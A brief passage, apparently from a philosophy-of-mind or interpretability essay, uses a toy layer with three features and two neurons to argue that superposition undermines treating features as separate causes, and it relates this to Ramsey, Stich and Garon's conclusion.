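Superposition makes this condition hard to meet exactly. In the layer with three features and two neurons, adding A lowers the reading for B from 1 to 0.5. Adding A when B and C are already present leaves no trace of any of the three. Ramsey, Stich and Garon's conclusion is most plausible for layers like this. A feature can be a separate cause when few others are active, but as more become active, we lose the ability to change one without changing the rest.
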